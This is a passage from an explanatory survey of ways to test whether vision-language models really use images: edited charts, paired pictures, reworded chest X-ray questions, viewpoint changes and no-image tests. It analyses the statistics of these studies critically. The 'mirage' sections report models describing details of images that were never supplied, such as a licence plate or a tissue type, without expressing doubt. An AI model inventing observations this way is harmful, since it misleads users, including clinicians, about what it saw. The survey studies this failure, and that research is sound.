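The paper proves only that swapping one fixed pair misses some label errors, although its abstract claims this for any set of swaps. Swapping B with C would expose a model that confuses A with B, because the model would still answer "B" where the tester expects "C". If the tester swaps each neighbouring pair in turn, from A and B to E and F, every permutation error is caught because none commutes with all of the swaps.

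### Results on charts

To apply the theory, Khanbayov and Kurban define the Equivariance-Consistency Score as the share of edits after which the model's answer matches the expected one. They also built REND-EQUIV, a dataset in which each chart comes with eight restyled versions and up to three edited ones. The possible edits are multiplying the data, adding to it, deleting the tallest bar, swapping two labels, and changing the axis range. The last is a control that leaves the correct answer unchanged.

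The study's main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered questions on 900 charts. On 97 of them it was confidently wrong, which means it answered the original chart incorrectly even though at least 75% of its answers to the restyled versions agreed. The score flagged 53.6% of these errors, at a threshold that also flagged 14% of correct answers. A check based on the probability the model assigned to its own answer flagged 25.8% of the errors at the same false-alarm rate.

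| Edit | Confident errors that it revealed |
|---|---|
| Multiply the data | 57 of 64 |
| Add to the data | 48 of 64 |
| Delete the tallest bar | 4 of 24 |
| Swap two labels | 2 of 31 |
| Change the axis range | 13 of 97 |

The rates follow the order predicted before measurement. However, if all 97 errors were fixed misreadings, changing the axis range would have revealed none of them. It revealed some, so at least some of the errors were not fixed misreadings. A model that misread charts erratically would also fail on the first two edits, so the high rates on those edits don't prove that the tested model's errors were affine.

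Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that the way they selected the 97 errors partly explains why a new axis range detected few of them. They chose errors that were stable under restyling, and a new axis range is a similar change. To avoid this problem, they took 200 wrong answers from three models without regard to agreement, and labelled 151 by hand as affine and 49 as permutations. The edits detected 92.1% of the affine errors and 29.8% of the permutation errors. However, "affine" may mean little more than "numerical", because any single wrong number fits some affine rule. For example, reading 10 as 15 could be adding 5 or multiplying by 1.5.

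They tested the relabelling advice on 150 chart questions with six labels each, applying both edits to every chart. Cyclic relabelling flagged 44.0% of the questions and the swap flagged 5.3%. They say this eightfold gain matches the ratio of 48 to 6, but those numbers count the permutations each edit misses, not the errors it catches. If all 720 permutations were equally likely, the swap would catch about 93% of them and cyclic relabelling about 99%. The experiment supports the claim that cyclic relabelling is better, but the similarity between the two ratios looks like a coincidence.

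The score's performance also depends on the chart type and the model. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged all 37 confident errors on pie charts but only 1 of the 30 on grouped bar charts. With InternVL2-8B, the label swap alone revealed 52.5% of confident errors, compared with 6.5% for the main model. This is consistent with the theory if the two models make different kinds of label error, but someone testing a new model would not know in advance which kind to expect.

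The theory also assumes that the model misreads the original and edited charts in the same way. This did not always hold, because deleting the tallest bar or adding to the data raised accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points. The method also requires the data behind the chart. For a trial on real charts, Khanbayov and Kurban redrew 218 charts from automatically extracted data and doubled the values. GPT-4o failed the test on 47.5% of them and Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on 22.0%. GPT-4o had answered 38.7% of the original questions wrongly, so on at least 8.8% of the charts it failed even though its first answer was right. A failed test shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one.

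Invariance tests remain useful for detecting errors that vary with style. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) measured how often three models' answers agreed across eight restyled versions of each chart. When they compared a question that a model had answered correctly with one it had not, agreement was higher for the correct one in 86% to 91% of cases. They also prove that if no single wrong answer accounts for more than half of the wrong answers to a chart, any answer that makes up more than half of all the answers is correct. A systematic misreading breaks that condition because it produces the same wrong answer each time, so even unanimous answers can be wrong.

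Training a model on its own most common answers can strengthen such errors. When Khanbayov and Kurban did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its majority answers became less accurate in all five runs. On chart types left out of training, accuracy fell by 10 to 27 percentage points.

### From charts to photographs

The theorems do not cover a model that relies on backgrounds, because its answer depends on the scene and not only on the correct answer. But a tester can still compare how a change affects the correct answer and the model's answer. For example, a tester could show a photograph of a cow in a pasture to two faulty models, one that bases its answer only on whether there is a pasture and one that always answers "cow".

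| Change to the photograph | Correct answer | Model that follows pastures | Model that always answers "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the pasture with another pasture | stays "cow" | passes | passes |
| Replace the pasture with a beach | stays "cow" | fails | passes |
| Remove the cow | becomes "no cow" | fails | fails |
| Remove the cow and replace the pasture with a beach | becomes "no cow" | passes | fails |

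Replacing one pasture with another cannot expose the model that relies on pastures, because the cue is still there. Replacing the pasture with a beach does expose it, so an invariance test can work on photographs if the change removes the misleading cue. The tester has to guess what that cue is, whereas removing the cow requires knowing only what the question is about. The last row shows why a test should not change the cow and the background at once, since the pasture model then passes.

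Removing the cow also exposes a model that answers "cow" when it detects either a cow or a pasture (overdetermination). Moving the cow to a beach does not expose this model, because it still detects the cow and answers correctly. Conversely, a model that answers "cow" only when it detects both a cow and a pasture passes the removal test but misses every cow on a beach. A tester therefore needs both kinds of change.

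When the only possible answers are "cow" and "no cow", a test that only checks whether the answer changes when the cow is removed cannot detect a model that is always wrong. Such a model would switch from "no cow" to "cow" and pass. To rule this out, the tester needs to know the correct answer for at least one picture.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, measure the amount and direction of change separately for models that read microscope slides. They ask a model the same question, such as whether dead tissue is present, about slides from two patients whose pathology reports give opposite answers. Both slides come from the same hospital or laboratory source and show the same type of cancer. The amount of change is the difference between the model's answer probabilities for the two slides, but a reaction to the colour of the stain would also increase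 it. They therefore also calculate a direction score, which is the share of pairs with a changed answer where the change went the right way, with 50% expected by chance.

A model with ordinary training scored 60.5% on direction, and one that Zhang and colleagues trained on such pairs scored 65.5%, so about a third of its changes were still in the wrong direction. Some of these may not be model errors, because a report describes the whole specimen while a slide shows only one section of it.

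### Changing the caption

For models that score how well an image and a text match, a tester can change the text instead. Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, used 40,000 photographs with five human-written captions each. He paraphrased the captions, for example by adding "In this image", and made false versions by replacing one word for an object, a colour or a number. Writing s(I, c) for the score of image I with caption c, he measured:

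- invariance error, the average of |s(I, c) − s(I, paraphrase)|, which should be small
- sensitivity gap, the average of s(I, c) − s(I, false caption), which should be large and positive
- positive rate, the share of false captions that scored lower than the original, which would be 50% by chance.

| Model | Invariance error | Sensitivity gap | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6% |
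| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8% |
| SigLIP large | 0.013 | 0.002 | 53.8% |
| SigLIP base (384 pixels) | 0.058 | −0.021 | 46.4% |

SigLIP large and OpenCLIP had similar invariance errors, but OpenCLIP scored the true caption higher than the false one nine times out of ten, while SigLIP large barely distinguished them. The smaller SigLIP model scored the false caption higher slightly more than half the time.

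Lee suggests that the training method explains the gap, because SigLIP models learn to score each image-text pair separately, while CLIP models learn to rank the right caption above others. He did not test this. Near-chance results are surprising for models that classify pictures well without extra training, so the set-up may partly explain them.

Even the better models detected some changes much more reliably than others. The original CLIP ViT-B/16 preferred the true caption in 95.5% of cases when the false caption named a different object, but in only 66.5% when the false caption gave a different number. Its overall rate fell from 86.6% to 74.7% when Lee paraphrased the caption before making it false, so a model can fail on a combination of changes that it mostly handles separately.

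A high positive rate still does not show which part of the picture the model used. If a photograph shows a cow in a pasture and the caption changes from "a cow" to "a dog", a model that links pastures with cows will also prefer the true caption.

### One question, two pictures

For models that answer in text, a tester can ask two questions about the same picture that have opposite answers. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) uses such pairs and gives credit only if both answers are right, so a model that always answers "yes" gets no credit. One pair is "Is there exactly one toilet in the image?" and "Are there exactly six toilets in the image?" A model could answer both correctly without the picture, because one toilet is far more common than six.

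Keeping the question but changing the picture so that the correct answer changes can expose a model that ignores the picture. VQAv2, a 2017 dataset of questions about images, introduced such pairs of pictures on a large scale after the answers in its predecessor proved easy to guess. In the earlier dataset, the answer to questions that began "Do you see a..." was "yes" 87% of the time. To build the pairs, annotators looked through up to 24 similar images to find one for which the same question had a different answer.

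*NaturalBench* (2024) automates much of this work. It started with pairs of captioned photographs that CLIP and another model had matched with the wrong captions. ChatGPT then wrote questions with different answers for the two pictures, and human annotators checked the results. Each item has two pictures and two questions. A model that ignores the pictures must answer each question the same way for both pictures, so it gets exactly half of the individual answers right and never gets all four answers in an item right.

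People got all four answers right on 92.1% of the items in *NaturalBench*. The best of 55 models, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, did so on 55.1%, although 86.1% of its individual answers were correct. If errors fell at random, a model with that accuracy would get all four answers right 55.0% of the time (0.861⁴), so the drop does not by itself show that o3 ignored the pictures. GPT-4o did somewhat worse than random errors would predict, with 39.6% instead of 44%. More recently, Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on part of the benchmark. It got 77.7% of individual answers right and all four right on 30.3% of items, where random errors would give 36%.

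The evidence that models repeat the same answer across pictures is clearer. Most models answered one question correctly for both pictures less often than they answered both questions correctly for one picture. *NaturalBench* then adjusted the threshold between the two possible answers so that a model had to answer differently for each picture. This raised the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly for both pictures from 65.0% to 94.0%. Forcing different answers also raises the chance rate from 25% to 50%, but that alone cannot explain the improvement. In most of the pairs that GPT-4o failed before the adjustment, changing the picture had moved its probabilities in the right direction, but not far enough to change its answer. The adjustment is not useful in practice because it requires knowing that the two answers differ.

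Relations between answers can also help when the correct answers are unlabelled. Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, give a model a multiple-choice question, then ask about each option separately. Only one option is correct, so a consistent model should accept the one it chose and reject the rest. Their score combines the probabilities from both steps without using the correct answer. They checked the score on tests with known answers. On one set of captions, InternVL-3.0-8B chose the correct caption 93.2% of the time, but met their joint standard for accepting it and rejecting the others on only 54.1% of questions.

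Asking about each option separately exposes a model that accepts them all, but all the questions are about the same picture. Shown a picture of an empty pasture, a model could choose "cow", accept "cow" when asked separately, and reject "horse" and "sheep". Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a biased model's answers may be consistent but wrong.

Paired pictures have a similar weakness, because two real photographs usually differ in more than one way. If one shows a cow in a pasture and the other a dog on a beach, a model that uses only the background can answer "Is there a cow?" correctly for both. *NaturalBench* reduces this risk by pairing similar pictures, but it does not control the background separately from the object. A model that passes must have used the pictures, but it may have relied on the background instead of the object.

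## Consistent answers that depend little on the image

Testers who cannot edit a picture can still remove or replace it. In a no-image test, the model receives only the question. In a blank-image test, it receives the question with a plain grey, white or black picture, and in an image-swap test, with a picture that belongs to another question. If the answer stays the same, the original picture was not necessary for it. Many of these tests have involved medical models, some of which gave consistent answers that seldom depended on the scan.

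### Rewording questions about chest X-rays

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) uses 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston, Valencia and Hanoi. Most ask whether a particular finding is present. GPT-4 reworded each question several times, for example by changing "pneumothorax" to "collapsed lung". GPT-5-mini then discarded any rewording that could have a different yes-or-no answer from the original for some chest X-ray, leaving 92,856. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged 500 pairs and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 91.6% of them, so a few of the remaining rewordings may still change the meaning.

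The paper reports nine models, although its main results list ten. On the Boston questions, the share of rewordings that flipped the answer ranged from 3.3% for a fine-tuned version of Google's MedGemma-4B to 36.8% for the radiology model RadFM.

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested whether consistent answers depended on the X-rays. They took 2,499 Boston questions about whether a finding was present and replaced each X-ray, first with a blank image and then with another patient's X-ray.

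| Model | Questions with a flip | Same answer with a blank image | Different answer with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B, the larger model, flipped half as often as MedGemma-4B, but its answers also depended less on the X-ray. CheXagent flipped most often, yet its answers depended on the X-ray less than MedGemma-4B's did, so the three models don't show a simple trade-off between consistency and dependence on the image. With blank images, MedGemma-4B flipped on 44.3% of such questions, more often than with real X-rays, so the real X-rays had made its answers steadier. MedGemma-27B flipped on only 15.2% with blank images.

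MedGemma-27B was slightly more accurate than MedGemma-4B on 1,842 questions with verified answers (74.8% against 71.2%), so the swap results don't show that it is worse at reading X-rays. Even a model that always answers correctly from the image would change its answer after a swap only if the two patients differ on the finding. If 11% of patients have the finding, two random patients differ 2 × 0.11 × 0.89, or 19.6%, of the time, which happens to be how often MedGemma-27B changed its answer.

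Which of the two models flips more also depends on how flips are counted. In the table above, a question counts as flipped if any of its rewordings changes the answer. In the paper's main results, each rewording counts separately, and MedGemma-27B has the higher rate on the Boston questions, 10.6% against 6.7%. The counting method alone can reverse the order. Suppose there are 100 questions with four rewordings each. Model A flips on all four rewordings of 10 questions, and model B flips on one rewording of 20 questions. A's rate is lower than B's per question (10% against 20%) but higher per rewording (10% against 5%).

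Counting is probably only part of the explanation. The final Boston set has 956 questions about whether a finding is present, but the blank-image comparison used 2,499, so that comparison seems to come from an earlier version of the set. The per-question rate also rises with the number of rewordings. For MedGemma-4B, it was 12.4% on questions with three rewordings and 18.2% on those with five.

### Four groups of answers

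In a companion paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, classify each answer by two tests at once. Write f(x, q) for the model's answer to question q about image x, and f(∅, q) for its answer without an image. An answer is consistent if

f(x, q) = f(x, qₖ) for every rewording qₖ

and image-reliant if

f(x, q) ≠ f(∅, q).

| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
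|---|---|---|
| Same answer to every rewording | Ideal | Dangerous |
| Different answer to at least one rewording | Fragile | Worst |

They applied this to MedGemma-4B, the radiology model LLaVA-Rad, and versions of both with extra training for consistency. The Boston set had up to 98 questions, and the correct answer was "yes" for about half of them. The set from PadChest, the Valencia collection, had up to 861, and the correct answer was "yes" for 81%. The share of unchanged answers below is the Dangerous and Worst groups combined.

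| Model | Boston: flipped | Boston: unchanged without image | PadChest: flipped | PadChest: unchanged without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42.9% | 55.1% | 81.7% | 42.9% |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers trained | 20.4% | 65.3% | 43.6% | 71.8% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers trained | 4.1% | 80.6% | 23.8% | 78.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 30.8% | 79.5% | 1.5% | 99.3% |
| LLaVA-Rad, trained | 21.8% | 67.9% | 25.4% | 64.9% |

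The original LLaVA-Rad had the lowest flip rate on PadChest (1.5%), so it would rank best on consistency alone, but 98.5% of its answers there were Dangerous.

Across the ten cases, the flip rate and the share of Dangerous answers had a correlation of −0.89. This is partly because a question with a flip cannot count as Dangerous. MedGemma-4B flipped on 81.7% of the PadChest questions, so at most 18.3% of its answers there could have been Dangerous. The share of all unchanged answers is not limited in this way, and its correlation with the flip rate is still −0.83. But without two PadChest cases, the original MedGemma-4B and the original LLaVA-Rad, that correlation is only −0.49. The ten cases are also not independent, because they come from five versions of two models.

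*Consistent but Dangerous* counts flips per question, so its rates are not comparable with the main results of *PSF-Med*. An appendix to *PSF-Med* also gives per-question rates, but they disagree with those in *Consistent but Dangerous*. For LLaVA-Rad on PadChest, the appendix gives a flip rate of 58.2%, compared with 1.5% in *Consistent but Dangerous*. One likely reason is that the two papers extract answers differently. *PSF-Med* searches the model's written reply for words such as "present" and "absent", while *Consistent but Dangerous* compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. The questions also differ. The 861 PadChest questions in *Consistent but Dangerous* come from a "flip bank", which in *PSF-Med* means questions chosen because a model's answer to them had flipped. If the term means the same in both papers, MedGemma-4B's 81.7% is partly a result of that choice.

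### What a perfect reader would score

Chance agreement is also a problem for the definition of image reliance when one answer is more common than the others. Suppose a model reads every X-ray correctly but answers "yes" whenever it has no image. If 81% of the correct answers are "yes", removing the image leaves 81% of its answers unchanged. The classification would then put 81% of its answers in the Dangerous group and 19% in the Ideal group, although the model uses every X-ray.

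More generally, a perfect reader gives the same answer without the image exactly when that answer is correct, so its share of unchanged answers equals its accuracy without images. For the PadChest questions, the published counts are enough to calculate that accuracy, because each question has only two possible answers and changing a wrong one makes it right.

| Model on PadChest | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image | Unchanged without image |
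|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42.3% | 98% | 42.9% |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers trained | 71.7% | 98% | 71.8% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers trained | 41.5% | 62% | 78.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 82.6% | 82% | 99.3% |
| LLaVA-Rad, trained | 61.7% | 96% | 64.9% |

Three of the five models answered at least 96% of the questions correctly without seeing the X-ray, and far fewer when they saw it. Always answering "yes" would be correct for only 81%, so the questions must contain other clues to their answers. A model that gave the same answers as one of these three without the X-ray, but answered every question correctly with it, would have kept 96% to 98% of its answers when shown the X-ray. Nearly all of its answers would then have been classified as Dangerous.

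By contrast, the original LLaVA-Rad was about as accurate without images as answering "yes" to every question would be. *PSF-Med* omits its PadChest scores from the main results because of its strong bias towards "yes". A perfect reader that gave the same answers without images would have kept about 82% of them after seeing the X-rays, whereas LLaVA-Rad kept 99.3%. The imbalance between "yes" and "no" answers therefore explains most of the headline figure of 98.5%. The X-rays improved the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

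The Boston questions give a fairer comparison. About half of their correct answers are "yes", so a model that answered every question correctly with the image and always answered "yes" without it would keep about half of its answers. The original MedGemma-4B kept 55.1%, which is close to half. LLaVA-Rad kept 79.5% and the fully trained MedGemma-4B kept 80.6%, both well above half even with the margin of error of 8 to 10 points on such small samples. If the wording of the Boston questions also gives clues to the answers, half is too low a baseline.

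An uneven mix of answers also distorts the accuracy within each group. On PadChest, MedGemma-4B was right on 96.2% of its Dangerous answers and 6.2% of its Ideal ones. All 219 of the trained LLaVA-Rad's Ideal answers were wrong, which is possible because the definition of Ideal does not require a correct answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that answers without a visual basis can look more reliable than answers with one.

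But a gap like this can appear even when a model uses every X-ray equally well. Take a model that answers "yes" whenever it has no image, and with the X-ray is right 80% of the time, whether the correct answer is "yes" (81% of questions) or "no" (19%). Its answer is unchanged when it also answers "yes" with the X-ray. This happens correctly on 64.8% of all questions (0.81 × 0.80) and wrongly on 3.8% (0.19 × 0.20), so 94% of the unchanged answers are right. Its answer changes when it answers "no" with the X-ray, which happens correctly on 15.2% of questions and wrongly on 16.2%, so only 48% of the changed answers are right.

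Sadanandan and Behzadan looked separately at questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no". A perfect reader that defaults to "yes" without an image would have no Dangerous answers on the "no" questions. The MedGemma version with five trained layers gave Dangerous answers to 76% of these questions, and the version with all layers trained did so on 100%. This rules out a default of "yes" as the explanation, but not other clues in the questions. The version with five trained layers answered 98% of all questions correctly without an image, so it mostly defaulted to "no" on the "no" questions. A perfect reader with the same defaults would also have kept those answers when given the image.

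### Swapped X-rays, black images and probabilities

Three further checks support the classification to different degrees. In the image-swap test, Sadanandan and Behzadan showed each model five random replacement X-rays for every question. Dangerous answers stayed the same in 78% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, and Ideal answers in 26% to 77%. This check is the most useful because unequal labels affect it less. If a question asks about a finding in one patient's X-ray, the correct answer often becomes "no" when another patient's X-ray replaces it, unless the finding is common, so a model that read X-rays perfectly would often change its answer.

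When a plain black image replaced the X-ray, 97% to 100% of the Dangerous answers stayed the same. This shows that leaving the image out of the input did not itself cause the no-image answers, but it adds little evidence about how the models use a real X-ray.

The last check used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to measure how far the probabilities of "yes" and "no" moved when the image was missing. The average was 0.12 for Dangerous answers and 1.14 for Ideal ones. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because an answer can change only if the probabilities cross the halfway point. For LLaVA-Rad on PadChest, the average was 0.26 and only 0.5% of questions had a value near zero, so the X-rays did affect the model's probabilities, though hardly ever enough to change its answer.

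The question alone and the X-ray alone might also each have been enough to produce an unchanged answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore treat the share of unchanged answers as an upper limit on reliance on text. For the MedGemma version with five trained layers, the share of Dangerous answers on PadChest was 95.7% for degenerative changes in the spine, which are common, and zero for infiltrates.

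### Training for consistency

The extra training gave the model the same X-ray with the original question and with a rewording, and rewarded only agreement between the two sets of answer probabilities. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for every input has no difference to reduce, so this training does not distinguish it from a model that bases its consistent answers on the X-ray.

MedGemma-4B used the image less as more of its layers were trained for consistency. On the balanced Boston questions, flips fell from 42.9% to 20.4% with five trained layers and to 4.1% with all 34, while the share of unchanged answers rose from 55.1% to 65.3% and then 80.6%. The effect evidently depends on the starting model, since the same kind of training reduced LLaVA-Rad's unchanged answers on both datasets. On PadChest, however, LLaVA-Rad's flips rose from 1.5% to 25.4% and its accuracy dropped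 by 21 points.

A model can also become more consistent without using the image much less. In *PSF-Med*, rewriting every question into one fixed form cut MedGemma-4B's flip rate from 15.6% to 12.4%. The model's answers matched those it gave with a blank image about as often as before (65.9%, compared with 66.4%), and its sensitivity to swapped X-rays stayed at about 30%. Suppressing one of the model's internal features also reduced flips, and slightly increased its use of the X-ray.

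As a remedy, Sadanandan and Behzadan propose rewarding consistency only when the answer differs from the no-image answer. This could do harm on data like the PadChest set, because when the no-image answer is correct, a model can earn the reward only by consistently giving a wrong answer. A reward based on pairs of images with different correct answers would avoid this problem.

### The same distance from every viewpoint

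The problem also occurs outside medicine and without reworded questions. In *Consistent Yet Wrong*, Bhat and Yamasaki (2026) built ViewDiag, a test in which a model estimates the distance in metres between two marked regions of a scene. The test has 1,308 questions about 176 pairs of regions in 80 indoor and driving scenes, with 2 to 10 camera views of each pair. Software calculated the correct distances from the geometry of each scene.

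Moving the camera does not change the distance between objects, so the correct answer is the same in every view. A model that measures the distance correctly gives a constant answer, but so does a model that always answers "2 metres". Changing the viewpoint tests invariance and cannot reveal a fixed error, so testers have to measure accuracy separately.

Bhat and Yamasaki report the average error along with two measures of how concentrated a model's answers are. One is the share of all answers taken up by the most common one. The other is the effective number of different answers:

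effective number = 1 / Σ p(y)²

Here p(y) is the share of answers equal to y. A model that uses five answers equally often has an effective number of 5.

| Model | Average error | Share of most common answer | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | 4.59 m | 1.0% | 449.8 |
| DepthLM | 5.77 m | 3.9% | 147.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.22 m | 19.4% | 12.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 6.40 m | 29.7% | 7.5 |
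| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.42 m | 40.1% | 7.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.79 m | 55.5% | 3.2 |

ZoeDepth estimates depth from images and has no language model, DepthLM is a vision-language model adapted to predict depth, and the other four are general vision-language models. LLaVA-1.6 gave the same number more than half the time, across kitchens, offices and streets. Because these measures pool pairs with different true distances, they can distinguish correct consistency from a fixed reply, which comparing views of a single pair cannot do. They also penalise a model that merely rounds to whole metres.

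ZoeDepth, the most accurate model in the table, was less consistent than a perfect reader would be. A perfect reader would give at most 176 different answers, one for each pair, but ZoeDepth's effective number was 450, so it often gave different answers for the same pair. However, even tiny decimal differences count as different answers.

Most of the error comes from the driving scenes. Qwen2-VL-7B was off by an average of 3.65 metres in the synthetic indoor scenes and 1.03 metres in the real indoor scenes, but by 16.57 metres in the driving scenes. Some models also misjudge the overall scale. Multiplying all its answers by a single best-fitting number cut VILA1.5-3B's average error from 15.14 to 6.84 metres, but the same correction changed the average error of most other models by less than a metre.

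Bhat and Yamasaki also compared the models' hidden states, the internal vectors from which a model computes its answer. They took 512 pairs of views for which a model had given the same distance to within 0.1 metres. In SpatialRGPT, a model built for spatial questions, the hidden states barely differed between views. In Qwen2-VL-7B and DepthLM, they differed noticeably in all 512 pairs. Bhat and Yamasaki call this "decision collapse" because different internal states lead to the same answer. A model that judged distance perfectly could show the same pattern, since its hidden states may change with the viewpoint while its answer correctly stays the same. DepthLM showed the pattern in every pair even though it was the most accurate of the vision-language models, so the comparison does not identify faulty models without the error figures.

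### Passing visual tests without pictures

A model that depends little on images may still score well on a visual benchmark if the answers can be worked out from the questions. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) begins by testing how models answer questions about missing images. Its test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions from 20 areas, such as "What is the license plate number shown?" On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate. When asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

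When also instructed to rely on the visual evidence, most of the models did this 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call it the mirage effect. GPT-5 judged which answers counted, and automatic judges can be wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which trains models to refuse when a picture is blank or irrelevant, found that both of its automatic judges overestimated the mirage rate compared with human labels.

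Next, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six established benchmarks with and without the pictures or videos. Two of the models were versions of Gemini, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, and the others were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. For each they calculated a "mirage score":

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average across the benchmarks. The average share kept across models ranged from 60% to 99% depending on the benchmark, and medical benchmarks were near the top of that range.

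Asadi and colleagues add that in every case, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them, but counts later in their paper do not fit this claim. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 335 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. That is 32.1%, less than half of its 68.8% accuracy with images. It also kept less than half of its with-image accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM, which covers general medicine. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept between 63% and 75% of theirs on the three benchmarks with published counts.

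ReXVQA is a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions with the images removed. On the private test questions, it beat all the leading image-text models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The language model predates the benchmark by about nine months, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training.

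This model cannot read X-rays at all, so its score shows that the questions and answer options contain enough patterns to predict the correct option. The comparison with radiologists is uneven because the model could learn the benchmark's patterns from 100,000 examples. This is a good reason not to treat a high ReXVQA score as evidence of skill with X-rays.

A model's accuracy without the image also depends on how the tester asks. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the image out without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, which has pictures from many academic subjects, it did better without the notice in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model proceeding as if an image were there picks up patterns that it does not use when guessing openly.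 They did not test this explanation, and the added instruction may have affected the answers in other ways. Benchmark designers who remove guessable questions by asking a model to guess will probably miss some.

### Why a high no-image score does not prove that a model ignores images

The mirage score compares a model's accuracy without pictures to its accuracy with them. A model that can guess 75% of the answers from the text alone and gets everything right with the pictures has a mirage score of 75%, even though it may base every answer on the pictures when it has them. A high score is evidence that the benchmark is a weak test of vision, because the model can mostly pass it without pictures. To learn whether the model uses the pictures it receives, a tester has to change them, for example by swapping in a picture with a different correct answer. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim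 that models never use images.

The ratio also ignores chance. On questions with two options, a model that guesses at random without images and scores 80% with them has a mirage score of 63%, although the text told it nothing. It helps to subtract the chance level from both figures:

share of above-chance accuracy kept = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

Correcting for chance makes a large difference in *HumanVQA*, which includes two-option questions from ten visual benchmarks. On these questions, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy fell from 88.4% with images to 54.3% without them, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 93.5% to 55.2%. Their mirage scores are 61% and 59%, close to the bottom of the range in *Mirage*, but without images they kept only 11% and 12% of their accuracy above chance. The two models could answer very few of the questions from the text.

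### Removing the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for comparing models more fairly on existing benchmarks. The tester runs every candidate model without images, removes each question that at least one model answered correctly, and compares the models with images on the remaining questions. The tester can also train a text-only model on the removed questions and delete any others that it can answer.

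They applied the basic version with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

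GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. The new gaps are small, about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, but GPT-5.1 lost an eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro.

B-Clean also removes many questions that do require the picture. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them is right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so B-Clean would discard about half of a set in which every question required the picture. With two options it would discard 88%. The remaining questions are biased because they are the ones that every model got wrong when guessing from the text. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on what was left of MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, perhaps because these wrong guesses still influenced its answers. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute or comparing them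 with scores of models that took no part in the cleaning.

### Newer models and missing pictures

Several later studies repeated these tests. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah and Haque (2026) found that 14 vision-language models gave mirage answers 57.3% to 75.0% of the time on 19,004 samples from ten kinds of visual question. Miah and Haque cut the rate to 7.5% without retraining the models, by using a separate CLIP encoder to check whether the picture was relevant to the question and withholding the answer if it was not. The check catches blank and unrelated pictures, but it would miss cases where the model ignores a relevant picture.

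Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the widest set of recent models in *Science Edge Evaluation*. They gave 28 models 1,116 questions about laboratory results such as spectra, gels and microscope images. The models included Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen3.8-Max, Grok 4.7 and four Intern models specialised in science. Together they gave 11,102 correct answers out of 31,248 (35.5%) with the images and 6,570 (21.0%) without them. The pooled mirage score is 59%.

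Han and colleagues had already removed or revised questions that could be answered from text alone, and the models still got a fifth of the remaining questions right without images. Some of those answers are lucky guesses, because part of the test is multiple choice. The models noted the missing visual evidence in only 9.2% of their no-image answers. Han and colleagues note that they prompted the models for an answer without inviting them to decline, so this figure is weak evidence of what the models would do if given that option.

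### Rewarding only correct answers

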